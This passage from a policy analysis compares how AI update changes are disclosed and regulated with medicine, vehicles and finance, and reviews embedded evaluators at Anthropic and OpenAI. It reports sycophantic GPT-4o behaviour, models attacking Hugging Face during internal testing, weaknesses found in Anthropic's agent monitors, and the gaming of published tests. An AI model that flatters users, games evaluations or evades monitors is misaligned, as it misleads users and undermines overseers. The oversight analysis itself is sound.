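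The June 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant, which made the model respond much better in simulated conversations about self-harm, is an example of this uncertainty. If GPT-5.5 Instant is a frontier model under SB 53, OpenAI had to decide whether the update was a substantial modification. Readers can't tell from OpenAI's framework how it would have decided.

A sycophantic personality would probably not fall under any of OpenAI's risk categories either. The closest category is "harmful manipulation", which OpenAI defines as the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and illustrates with influence campaigns and election interference. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and prefers to monitor for it after release.

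A system prompt edit is even easier to leave out. SB 53 defines a frontier model by how the developer trained it, and a new instruction involves no training. Someone could argue that the prompt is part of the model, because the law describes an AI model broadly as a "machine-based system", but a one-line edit would still have to amount to a substantial modification. The Grok incidents of 2025 showed that the length of an edit is a poor guide to its effects. The rules would apply to a similar edit, if at all, only after it had caused a reportable incident.

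None of the rules requires a report on lower quality, such as the loss Anthropic accepted when it reduced Claude Code's reasoning effort. A less capable model usually poses less risk of catastrophe, so it would count as similarly safe or safer under the Code. The Code does list an increase in the computing power used for answers as a possible reason to update a model report. By that standard, restoring the higher setting in April was closer to a reportable change than the reduction users complained about. However, Anthropic had presumably assessed the model at high effort before launch.

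A developer can voluntarily disclose all three changes, and SB 53 encourages reports that exceed its minimum. Anthropic has proposed a federal law that would require developers to update their system cards when they have "substantially modified" a model, but the proposal doesn't define that term either.

### Disputes over missing reports

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice publicly accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 in 2026. In February it alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 53 makes it an offense for a large developer not to follow its own framework. OpenAI denied violating the law. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project argued that if the commitments were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was "committed to enforcing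 the laws of our state".

The September complaint was about missing information. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project found at least three violations, involving the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The system cards for these models don't mention the risk tiers in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which cover cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and chemical ones, and loss of control.

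OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shares its findings in system cards and safety frameworks. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit legal requirements.

The complaint about the tiers themselves is only partly convincing. OpenAI wrote that it uses them "where appropriate and practicable", did not explicitly promise to publish each model's tier, and has not yet defined any tiers for harmful manipulation. For cyberattacks, readers also lose little, because OpenAI rated Astra "critical" under the Preparedness Framework, and that rating describes much the same abilities as the highest tier in the newer document.

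The complaint is more serious for loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct a model or shut it down. SB 53 requires a developer to summarize every catastrophic-risk assessment it makes under its framework and to include the results. OpenAI writes that it currently estimates this risk, but the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no such category, and Forlini found no corresponding section in the system cards. The alignment tests in the cards are clearly relevant, but readers can't tell from the scores which tier OpenAI thinks Astra has reached or why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

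These complaints are allegations by an advocacy group, which can't itself sue under SB 53. California does not appear to have taken any public enforcement action over a missing or late report, so no court has yet ruled on how much detail a summary needs or when a modification is substantial. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists the level of detail in company frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The Attorney General could begin by asking OpenAI to explain what it means by "substantially modified," since its framework doesn't. This would not require proof that any particular update was dangerous.

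## How medicine, vehicles and finance handle changes after approval

California and New York leave AI developers to decide which modifications count as substantial. Makers of drugs, medical devices and cars also classify many of their own changes, but regulators can check and overrule those decisions. Listed companies have a fixed deadline for warning investors about serious errors in their published accounts.

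| Rules | Who classifies the change or error? | Evidence owed | When and to whom | Who investigates failures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical AI | Manufacturer, under a plan the regulator approved | Tests against limits in the plan | Plan to the regulator before sale, updates to users | Manufacturer and regulator |
| US drug manufacturing | Manufacturer, but the regulator can overrule it | Studies of the change's effects | Regulator, before the change, as it happens or once a year | Manufacturer and regulator |
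| Vehicle software, UN rules | Manufacturer, through an audited process | A record of the update's purpose, effects and tests | Approval authority, before release if the update affects the approval | Approval authority |
| US vehicle defects | Manufacturer or regulator | Description and history of the defect | Regulator within 5 working days, then owners | Regulator |
| US company accounts | Directors, officers or the outside auditor | Which accounts are wrong, and the known facts | The public within 4 business days | Regulator |

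### Change plans for medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application when a manufacturer changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A company that regularly retrains its AI would have to submit repeated applications. Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers include a "predetermined change control plan" in a device's application. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes listed in it without applying again. The law covers every type of device, as the FDA pointed out in a webinar.

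The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts of a plan for an AI device:

- The description of modifications is a short list of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, with a reason for each.
- The modification protocol covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, including the limits a new version has to meet.
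- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and what all of them do together.

The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same basic arrangement.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, an AI model sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable, and the manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, false alarms have to fall significantly, and the model's sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, has to stay within a fixed margin of the original device's. If the new version meets both requirements, the manufacturer updates the labeling, informs users and releases it. If it fails because of the change itself, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release it.

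Showing that a new version stays within a fixed margin of the old one is harder than finding no significant difference. Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points, the old alarm detects 90 of 100 emergencies, and the new one detects 88 of another 100. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the true drop in the detection rate could plausibly be almost 11 points, so the new version fails. If the alarms instead detected 900 and 880 emergencies out of 1,000 each, the drop would probably be no more than 4.7 points, and the new version would pass.

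OpenAI does roughly the opposite when it calls two models comparable because it found no significant difference. Its extremism test seems to have so few prompts that GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed a test with a 5-point margin.

A plan also restricts unexpected improvements. In a variation on the FDA's example, the retrained alarm turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer must file a new application before promoting this ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

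The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the version just before it, and checking functions that the manufacturer didn't mean to change. It also recommends a public summary of the planned changes, testing methods and performance requirements, with trade secrets left out. Users could then know in advance what standard an update has to meet. OpenAI published no such standard for the regressions it accepted in GPT-5.1.

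After release, the manufacturer monitors the device and generally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that the device may have caused. If a company does not follow its approved plan, the FDA can have the product seized or ask a court to stop its sale.

### Drug manufacturing changes

The eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, which sets US rules for approved drugs, requires a drug maker that changes an ingredient, a machine or a factory to assess the effect before distributing the changed drug. What the maker must do next depends on how likely the change is to harm the drug's quality in ways that matter for safety or effectiveness.

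| Potential for harm | Example | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | A different sterilization method | Wait for the FDA's approval |
| Moderate | A container change that doesn't affect the drug's quality | Notify the FDA at least 30 days before distribution |
| Moderate, in categories the FDA has selected | A stronger warning on the label | Notify the FDA and start immediately |
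| Minimal | Less of an ingredient that only affects color | Report it in the next annual report |

The FDA (2004) adopted these rules to carry out a 1997 law. A company that needs approval or gives 30 days' notice must submit a detailed description of the change, the methods it used to assess its effects, and the resulting data. For minor changes, the annual report must include the date of each one and any test data.

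The company chooses the category, but during the 30 days the FDA can respond that the change needs approval. If the FDA later rejects a change that is already on the market, it can order the company to stop distributing the drug. Companies can also agree with the FDA beforehand on tests and limits, which may move a type of change into a less demanding category.

The categories depend on a change's possible harm, not its size. A manufacturer needs approval to replace one step in a sterile process, even if the drug's formula stays the same. Under a similar rule for AI, adding one sentence about how Grok should handle political topics could need more review than a large rewrite of its serving code.

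The rules also let companies add a stronger warning without waiting for approval. Equivalent rules for AI would need the same exception so that OpenAI could still change GPT-4o's system prompt on a Sunday night to reduce harm.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Other postmarketing reports* requires a manufacturer to alert the FDA within three working days if a drug already in distribution turns out to have a serious quality problem, such as contamination.

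### Vehicle software and recalls

In the EU and many other places outside the United States, a government authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) extends this system to software updates. Manufacturers first need a certificate for their process for managing updates. itemis' *UNECE R156* explains that manufacturers must be able to prove at any time which software runs on which vehicle type.

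For each update, the vehicle manufacturer records its purpose, the systems it may affect, whether it affects their approval, and confirmation that it passed testing. An update can affect approval if, for example, earlier test results no longer cover the updated vehicle, and the manufacturer may then need to have the approval extended before release. Owners must be able to find out what an update will change before it runs and, afterwards, whether it succeeded.

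The record wouldn't necessarily contain the test scores that outsiders want from AI developers, but it would have to state which functions an update may affect. OpenAI's April 2025 release note for GPT-4o barely did that.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, without government approval of each vehicle type, and can send out updates without permission. Once a manufacturer determines that a vehicle has a safety defect, it has five working days to report the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The report includes the number of vehicles, a description of the defect, the events that led to the conclusion and the planned remedy. The manufacturer must normally notify owners within 60 days. NHTSA can also investigate a suspected defect itself and order a recall.

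Carmakers can carry out some recalls through software updates. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million US vehicles because the controls on its Autopilot driver-assistance system might not do enough to prevent misuse. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had been investigating for more than two years. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but agreed to send an over-the-air update with additional warnings and checks.

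In April 2024, NHTSA opened another investigation to determine whether the update worked. Some updated cars had crashed, and the agency's own preliminary tests had raised concerns. It also noted that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and let drivers easily reverse it. Nobody outside OpenAI had comparable powers to check the fixes it made after the GPT-4o rollback, which was one of the complaints in the Georgetown Law brief.

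### Accounts that investors should no longer trust

US-listed companies report important events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on the public Form 8-K. Under Item 4.02, a company has four business days to announce that investors should no longer rely on accounts it has published. The deadline runs from the day its directors, or officers with the authority to decide, conclude that an error makes the accounts unreliable. The company identifies the affected periods, describes the facts it knows, and states whether it has discussed them with its outside auditor. The auditor can also trigger an announcement by concluding that its own report is unreliable.

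The company can issue the warning before it has the correct figures, because the aim is to stop people from using the wrong ones. It normally publishes restated accounts later, with the old and new numbers. System cards have no equivalent of this early warning, and nobody outside the developer has the auditor's role.

Under the rule, a company can still decide that an error was too small to make its old accounts unreliable and correct it in a later report. In March 2022 Paul Munter, then the SEC's acting chief accountant, noted that these corrections had grown from about 35 percent of restatements in 2005 to nearly 76 percent in 2020. Companies may have been making smaller errors, but Munter warned them against biased judgments of what matters to investors. AI developers have a similar incentive to decide that an update isn't "substantial".

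### An illustration: GPT-4o's update as a change plan

The illustrative plan below applies the FDA's format to OpenAI's April 2025 update. No such rule covered that update, and all the limits are invented.

| Part | Entry in the illustrative plan | What happened in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned change | Retrain the model's personality, with users' ratings as at most 10 percent of the reward | OpenAI added the ratings but published no weight |
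| Capability | At most 1 point worse than both the launch version and the current one | Results "generally looked good", without scores |
| Forbidden answers | At most 0.5 points more than both earlier versions | No published results |
| User approval | At least as high as for the current version | Test users preferred the new version |
| Spot check | No release if two of ten testers independently report an unplanned change in tone, until a test measures it | Some testers found the model slightly off |
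| Sycophancy | At most 150 cases of harmful validation per 100,000 chats | No test in the release process |
| After release | Start a rollback within 24 hours if the model exceeds a limit | Staff saw the fault on Sunday and began the rollback on Monday |

OpenAI could have set the limits on capability, forbidden answers and approval before it started training, and the April version would probably have met them. If the plan had contained only these limits, OpenAI could have released the same sycophantic model with a regulator's permission, which might have made its testers' doubts even easier to dismiss.

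The sycophancy limit would have stopped a version that produced 500 harmful cases per 100,000 chats, but it is easy to include that limit now that the fault is known. A plan can't contain a limit for a fault that neither the company nor the regulator has thought of, so its value here depends on whether writing it would have led someone to think of sycophancy.

There is a fairly good chance that it would have. For the impact assessment, OpenAI would have had to describe the risks of rewarding answers that users like. Flattery is an obvious one, and OpenAI's Model Spec already addressed it. OpenAI would also have had to consider the combined effect of the changes, which it later suspected had caused the fault. A reviewer might have rejected "a better personality" as a planned change because it isn't specific enough to test.

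Other faults would be much harder to anticipate. For example, a plan written before July 2025 could not have included a test for the viral posts that led Grok 4 to give its surname as "MechaHitler".

The spot-check rule could catch an unexpected fault because testers don't have to name the problem in advance. But it would delay good models. If each of ten testers independently had a 10 percent chance of objecting to a model with nothing wrong, at least two would object about 26 percent of the time. Requiring three objections would reduce this to about 7 percent but make real faults easier to miss. OpenAI would need records of past spot checks to choose a sensible number of objections to require.

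Comparing each version with the launch version, as in Anthropic's old rule for retesting models, would help developers detect gradual change. The New York Times reported that the version OpenAI restored in April was already sycophantic, so a comparison with only that version would have understated the problem.

The FDA also suggests that manufacturers consider rerunning old patient data on an updated model and telling patients about any clinically significant differences in the results. After the rollback, OpenAI could have searched the withdrawn version's responses for dangerous advice and contacted the users who received it, although this would have raised privacy problems.

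### What AI rules could copy

Sorting changes by potential harm would work better than a single test of whether a modification is "substantial". A developer could release a minor fix immediately and list it later, but wait for a review before changing how a model responds to people in distress. Deciding which category a change belongs in would be difficult, since developers can misjudge a change, as OpenAI did with the April GPT-4o update.

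Committing to limits in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that a regression is acceptable. OpenAI, for example, overruled its testers when it already had a finished model that users liked. But limits can be too lenient, and a regulator that knows less than the developer may not notice.

Deadlines are probably the easiest part to copy, because they require neither approval nor agreement on how to measure a model's personality. OpenAI could have met NHTSA's five-day limit in 2025, since it saw the fault on Sunday 27 April and published its long account on Friday 2 May. Anthropic fixed the Claude Code bug on 10 April 2026 and explained it nine working days later. The SEC's limit is four business days, but Anthropic took four weeks to correct Claude Opus 4's hacking rate in the system card after publishing the right figure elsewhere.

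However, a deadline has no effect until the company reaches a conclusion. Anthropic received complaints about Claude Code for weeks before it understood the causes, and a company that would rather not report a fault could investigate slowly. NHTSA can then open its own investigation, so a deadline for AI developers would work better if a regulator could do the same.

*Safe before sale*, a 2023 report by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, recommended FDA-style oversight of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Developers would have to show that their models are safe, and regulators could examine the evidence directly.

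### Where the comparison breaks down

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell argued that simply copying drug approval would work poorly for the most advanced AI models, partly because the product is hard to define and the harms are so uncertain. They thought better testing methods and experience with other kinds of regulation could solve some of these problems.

A change plan for a medical device has to stay within the device's intended use. The intensive care alarm detects one kind of event in one kind of patient, so its manufacturer can collect suitable cases and count the errors. People use ChatGPT for tax questions, homework, companionship and medical advice. OpenAI could exclude medical advice from the intended use, but people would still ask for it. A company that sells a homework tutor built on GPT-6 Luna could define an intended use much more easily than OpenAI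 could for ChatGPT.

The FDA faces the same problem with devices that use generative AI. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that these devices may accept open-ended inputs and give different answers to similar prompts. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on them with 26 questions (Lenz, *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026). According to MedTech Dive, no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way in September 2026. The FDA's change plans are therefore still largely untested on the kind of model that AI developers update.

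Measures are also less settled for conversational AI than in medicine. Doctors can establish whether a patient became unstable, but experts may disagree about whether a sympathetic answer was supportive or sycophantic. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* describes one possible solution from the discussion paper, a "competency assessment" inspired by the way doctors train, which would combine standard tests with confirmation in clinical use. That could work for a medical chatbot because medicine has recognized standards of competence, but there are no similar agreed standards for a general-purpose chatbot.

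The number of updates is a practical obstacle to requiring advance notice. If OpenAI had needed to give 30 days' notice before each of its four changes to "chat-latest" between late June and late November 2026, the waiting periods would have totaled 120 days out of roughly 150. The wait would also have delayed updates that made the model safer. Change plans avoid the wait, but only for changes a company can list in advance. Because OpenAI builds an update from whichever small training changes test well, it often won't know what the update contains until late in the process.

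Many companies also build on models they don't control. A manufacturer can't write a change plan for a foundation model that another company may retrain, and Katten notes that monitoring may have to cover that model too. The FDA suggests in its discussion paper that foundation model developers could give it confidential files about their models. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this to a gel capsule maker sharing the capsule's ingredients with the FDA but not with the drug company that uses it.

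These files would be voluntary, so the FDA could still lack information about the models it most wanted to examine. A file wouldn't amount to approval of the model, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), and the device maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe and effective. The maker would have to do this without seeing everything the FDA knew about the model in its product.

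RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received competing advice in more than 500 comments on the discussion paper. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports assessing a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do, but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools.

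Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, doesn't think the device rules fit all AI, even in medicine. He wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centers develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He opposes leaving those models unregulated.

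## Whether developers should disclose more about how updates are tested

Regulators of drugs and cars can obtain a manufacturer's evidence about a change. With most updates to AI models, the public depends on what the developer decides to publish. The argument for publishing more has four steps:

1. Updates can change how safely a model behaves.
2. Outsiders can't judge an update without the developer's test results or tests of their own.
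3. Developers mostly publish results for changes they choose to document, or after a failure that everyone can see.
4. The public record is therefore a biased sample of all updates.

Even if all four are true, developers might still be right to withhold some results, because disclosure also has drawbacks. But if they did, nobody could use the public record to work out how often updates go wrong.

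### Whether updates change safety

OpenAI's simulated conversations about self-harm show how much an update can matter. GPT-5.5 Instant did far better after its June 2026 update, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which replaced it for subscribers in August, lost part of that gain. Subscribers would have gone through both changes without changing any settings.

A lower score doesn't always mean a greater risk, as OpenAI's trials of Sol with real users suggested, and most updates may be harmless. The argument for disclosing more still holds if some updates matter and developers can't reliably predict which ones. OpenAI expected the April 2025 GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle, but afterwards listed among its lessons that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

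### What outsiders can find out without the results

Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, and programmers noticed the decline in Claude Code before Anthropic could confirm it. This is good evidence that outsiders can detect some faults without help. They are much worse at finding the cause, as the AMD complaint about Claude Code showed, and they mostly detect obvious faults.

Detecting a rare fault requires a large test. In the invented A/B test used earlier to explain GPT-4o's failure, harmful validation rose from 100 to 500 cases per 100,000 chats. An outside group would need about 2,900 realistic chats with each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that rise. A university could afford this, but it would have to know which fault to look for and still have access to the old version. OpenAI has often removed the old version from ChatGPT by the time anyone suspects a fault.

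A more difficult objection is that publishing the developer's test results might not have helped. The April 2025 version of GPT-4o did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations and A/B test, so publishing those results at launch could have reassured people about a bad model. The length limit in Claude Code's system prompt also passed weeks of testing.

However, a list of OpenAI's tests would have been informative even if every score was good, because readers could have noticed that it had no sycophancy evaluation. For this kind of fault, knowing what a developer tested may be more useful than knowing how well the model did.

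Unpublished evidence can also change an expert's judgment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read a private version of part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. But after reading the private version's examples of past misbehavior and of how Anthropic's monitors had responded, METR thought the monitors were weaker, and some ways of sabotaging safety research more likely, than the public information suggested. Those examples came from a risk report, but an update's full test results could change a reader's view in the same way.

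### Which results developers publish

Of the eleven release-note entries compared earlier, only the one on dictation included a measured comparison with the previous version. The long accounts of GPT-4o, Claude Code and Grok all followed public complaints. When OpenAI found a fault in o4-mini through its own monitoring, it published only a short note. The note may have been short because the fault was less serious, or because developers mainly explain problems the public has already seen.

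The claim that developers disclose too little about how they test updates is weaker for retrained models than it was in 2025. OpenAI now often publishes safety scores for these models on release day, including regressions that users might never have discovered. The claim is still largely true of new system prompts, default settings and routers, for which developers rarely publish any test results.

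### The selection effect

Suppose a developer releases 100 updates. Ten of them are harmful, people notice three of those, and the developer explains two.

A reader of the two postmortems can learn how those faults arose and which tests missed them. The reader also knows that at least two updates were harmful. But the same two postmortems could come from very different developers:

| Invented developer | Harmful updates in 100 | Noticed | Explained |
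|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| A safer developer | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A more dangerous developer | 40 | 3 | 2 |
| The example above with better monitoring | 10 | 8 | 6 |

The first three developers have identical public records, although one releases twenty times as many harmful updates as another. The developer with better monitoring looks three times worse than before, even though its updates are no more dangerous and its users are better off. Ranking companies higher for having fewer postmortems would reward those that notice or admit the fewest problems.

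The two explained faults are also unlikely to be typical. People immediately notice Thai characters in an English answer but may never notice slightly worse advice about drug doses. A developer that designed new tests only around its past postmortems would get better at catching conspicuous faults. The seven harmful updates that nobody noticed might still be in use, since nobody had a reason to reverse them.

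Postmortems can also make a developer look worse than it is, because they describe only the faults that got through its tests. If the tests stopped 40 harmful updates and missed ten, they caught 80 percent of the harmful updates, but the postmortems would be the same if the tests had caught none. A careful developer therefore has a reason to publish more about its testing.

Publishing results for every update would remove most of this bias, but a random sample would take less work. If an evaluator picked 20 of the 100 updates at random and could recognize any harmful ones, it would find two of the ten harmful updates on average and miss all ten only about 10 percent of the time. This works only if the developer doesn't choose the sample and the evaluator has tests for the right faults. Having those tests is again the difficult part.

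### The case for restraint

Published tests are easier to game. If a company knows that journalists will compare its sycophancy scores, it can train the model to do well on the sycophancy test without making it more honest in ordinary chats. Developers can reduce this problem by publishing a test's subject, size and result while keeping the questions secret, but this doesn't prevent gaming because the developer still has the questions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the 13 companies it assessed adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with their tests.

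Details can also help attackers and competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both reasons for not publishing everything relevant to its safety work, and mentions information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive. A developer that announces its new version is easier to jailbreak also tells attackers which model to try. A short delay could help, and according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI wants time to fix what outside assessors find before they publish it. But these reasons don't apply to every result. A competitor learns very little about how to build a model from the fact that GPT-6 Luna encourages dependence more often than its predecessor.

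Notices about every small change can be useful even if most people ignore them, as they probably would. A few specialists found the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5's long system card, and their objections changed the product. Developers could keep a complete, searchable list of changes for such readers and message users only when a change might affect them. Someone who received bad medical advice from a withdrawn version needs that message much more than a note about a change in tone.

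The objection about incentives is harder to answer. Lawyers suing OpenAI have quoted its first post on sycophancy as an admission, and they would have had less to quote if the company had published nothing. Reporters can also write about a disclosed regression more easily than an undisclosed one. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies try to avoid very low transparency rankings but have little incentive to earn very high ones.

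Saying nothing also carries some risk, because reporters or prosecutors may uncover what a company left out, as the New York Times did with GPT-4o. But a company that expects its records to stay private still has a reason to say little. A law requiring every developer to disclose the same information would remove much of the disadvantage of being honest. Lawmakers could also restrict the use of these reports in lawsuits, though this could make it harder for people who were harmed to prove their case.

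### Confidential reports

A developer can avoid many of these drawbacks by giving its test results to a regulator or an independent evaluator, which publishes only the conclusions. EU and California rules already provide for some confidential reports, though mostly about severe risks. A regulator that received results for every update could count the harmful ones, including those the press never reported.

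The public then has to trust the regulator or evaluator, and the developer may still control what others can check. In November 2026 a UK parliamentary committee asked about redactions in a METR report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the redacted information could speed up other AI developers. White refused to give the committee the full report but accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

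Evaluators can make such redactions less misleading by disclosing their effect. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the conclusions depended on the removed information. Readers then at least know how much they are taking on trust. An evaluator that checked an update could do the same without publishing the test questions or the training method.

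### What the transparency indices measure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known comparison of what AI companies disclose. The 13 companies in its December 2025 edition scored an average of about 41 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36.

The fall is somewhat hard to interpret because this was the first edition to change the original criteria, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* explains. But some companies became less open. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

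The overall scores are a poor measure of how companies handle changelogs, version names and retirements. They combine subjects such as training data, energy use and usage policies, so a company could raise its total without improving its release notes. The researchers' more relevant finding is that companies tested their main models extensively but often gave too little detail about their methods for anyone else to repeat the tests.

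An annual index also can't keep up with updates. The 2025 edition assessed one main model per company. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* lists o3 for OpenAI, Claude 4 for Anthropic and Gemini 2.5 for Google. Within a year, the three companies had withdrawn these models, redirected requests for them or scheduled their retirement.

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, looks more closely at what happens after release. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), it reviewed more than 150 documents to see how 13 providers had progressed on practices such as sharing usage information and reporting incidents. Even complete incident reporting would leave out failures that nobody noticed.

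### Evaluators inside the companies

Since autumn 2026, a few outside evaluators have been able to look for problems that nobody has reported. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

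On 15 October, Anthropic announced much wider access for six METR employees. They have company equipment and can use internal tools about as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to 春夏冬's article, Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the six as they would to alignment colleagues. It normally withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture.

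Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions in categories agreed beforehand, but it decides what belongs in them, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

In September, Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements that give four organizations considerably less access than that. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI will decide on each request for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

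Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for a four-month pilot. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo was already warning that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly so much that Apollo couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

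These limits would have mattered in April 2025, when the best warnings about GPT-4o were the impressions of expert testers and, if the New York Times is right, messages in a Slack channel. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal Slack and that only two groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Under these terms, an assessor could have examined every good score GPT-4o received without learning that its testers were worried.

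### Whether the access covers routine updates

OpenAI says its initial assessments focus on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". That description does not include routine changes to ChatGPT. The table compares what each group will examine with what an outside check on updates would need.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Connection to routine updates |
|---|---|---|
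| METR at Anthropic | Levels of risk, incidents and how safeguards work | Could examine them, but has no announced duty to |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | None announced |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and monitoring | Indirect, if a released model comes from that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of selected alignment tests used after post-training | Closest, since updates often involve post-training |
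| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Indirect |

Transluce's six-week pilot comes closest because Transluce will assess the tests themselves, including those for deception and manipulation. It might find that a test is missing, which was the main problem with GPT-4o. But it will see only some of OpenAI's evaluations, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

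Evaluators have good reason to want to examine models during training. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught that. To check updates, evaluators would also have to keep examining models after release, when developers change prompts, settings and routing.

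They would also have to test more than the model. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of Hugging Face, has warned that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the software around it, EconoTimes reports. All three faults in Claude Code in spring 2026 were in that software or its settings. METR's position at Anthropic seems broad enough for it to investigate such faults, but without customer data it could have trouble finding those that appear only in real conversations.

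Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and targeted investigations after serious incidents or "material changes". They focus on companies' internal use of AI, but the same arrangement would suit updates to public products. A developer could give evaluators a complete list of its changes, including prompt edits, along with its test results. The evaluators could then choose a random sample of the changes and publish how many had made the product worse.

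Quarterly reports would come too late to stop a given bad update, since a version can be released and retired between two reports. But they would provide an estimate of how often updates fail, which postmortems can't do, however many are published. OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader assessment in early 2027 and haven't settled the details, so they could still include a few ordinary ChatGPT updates.
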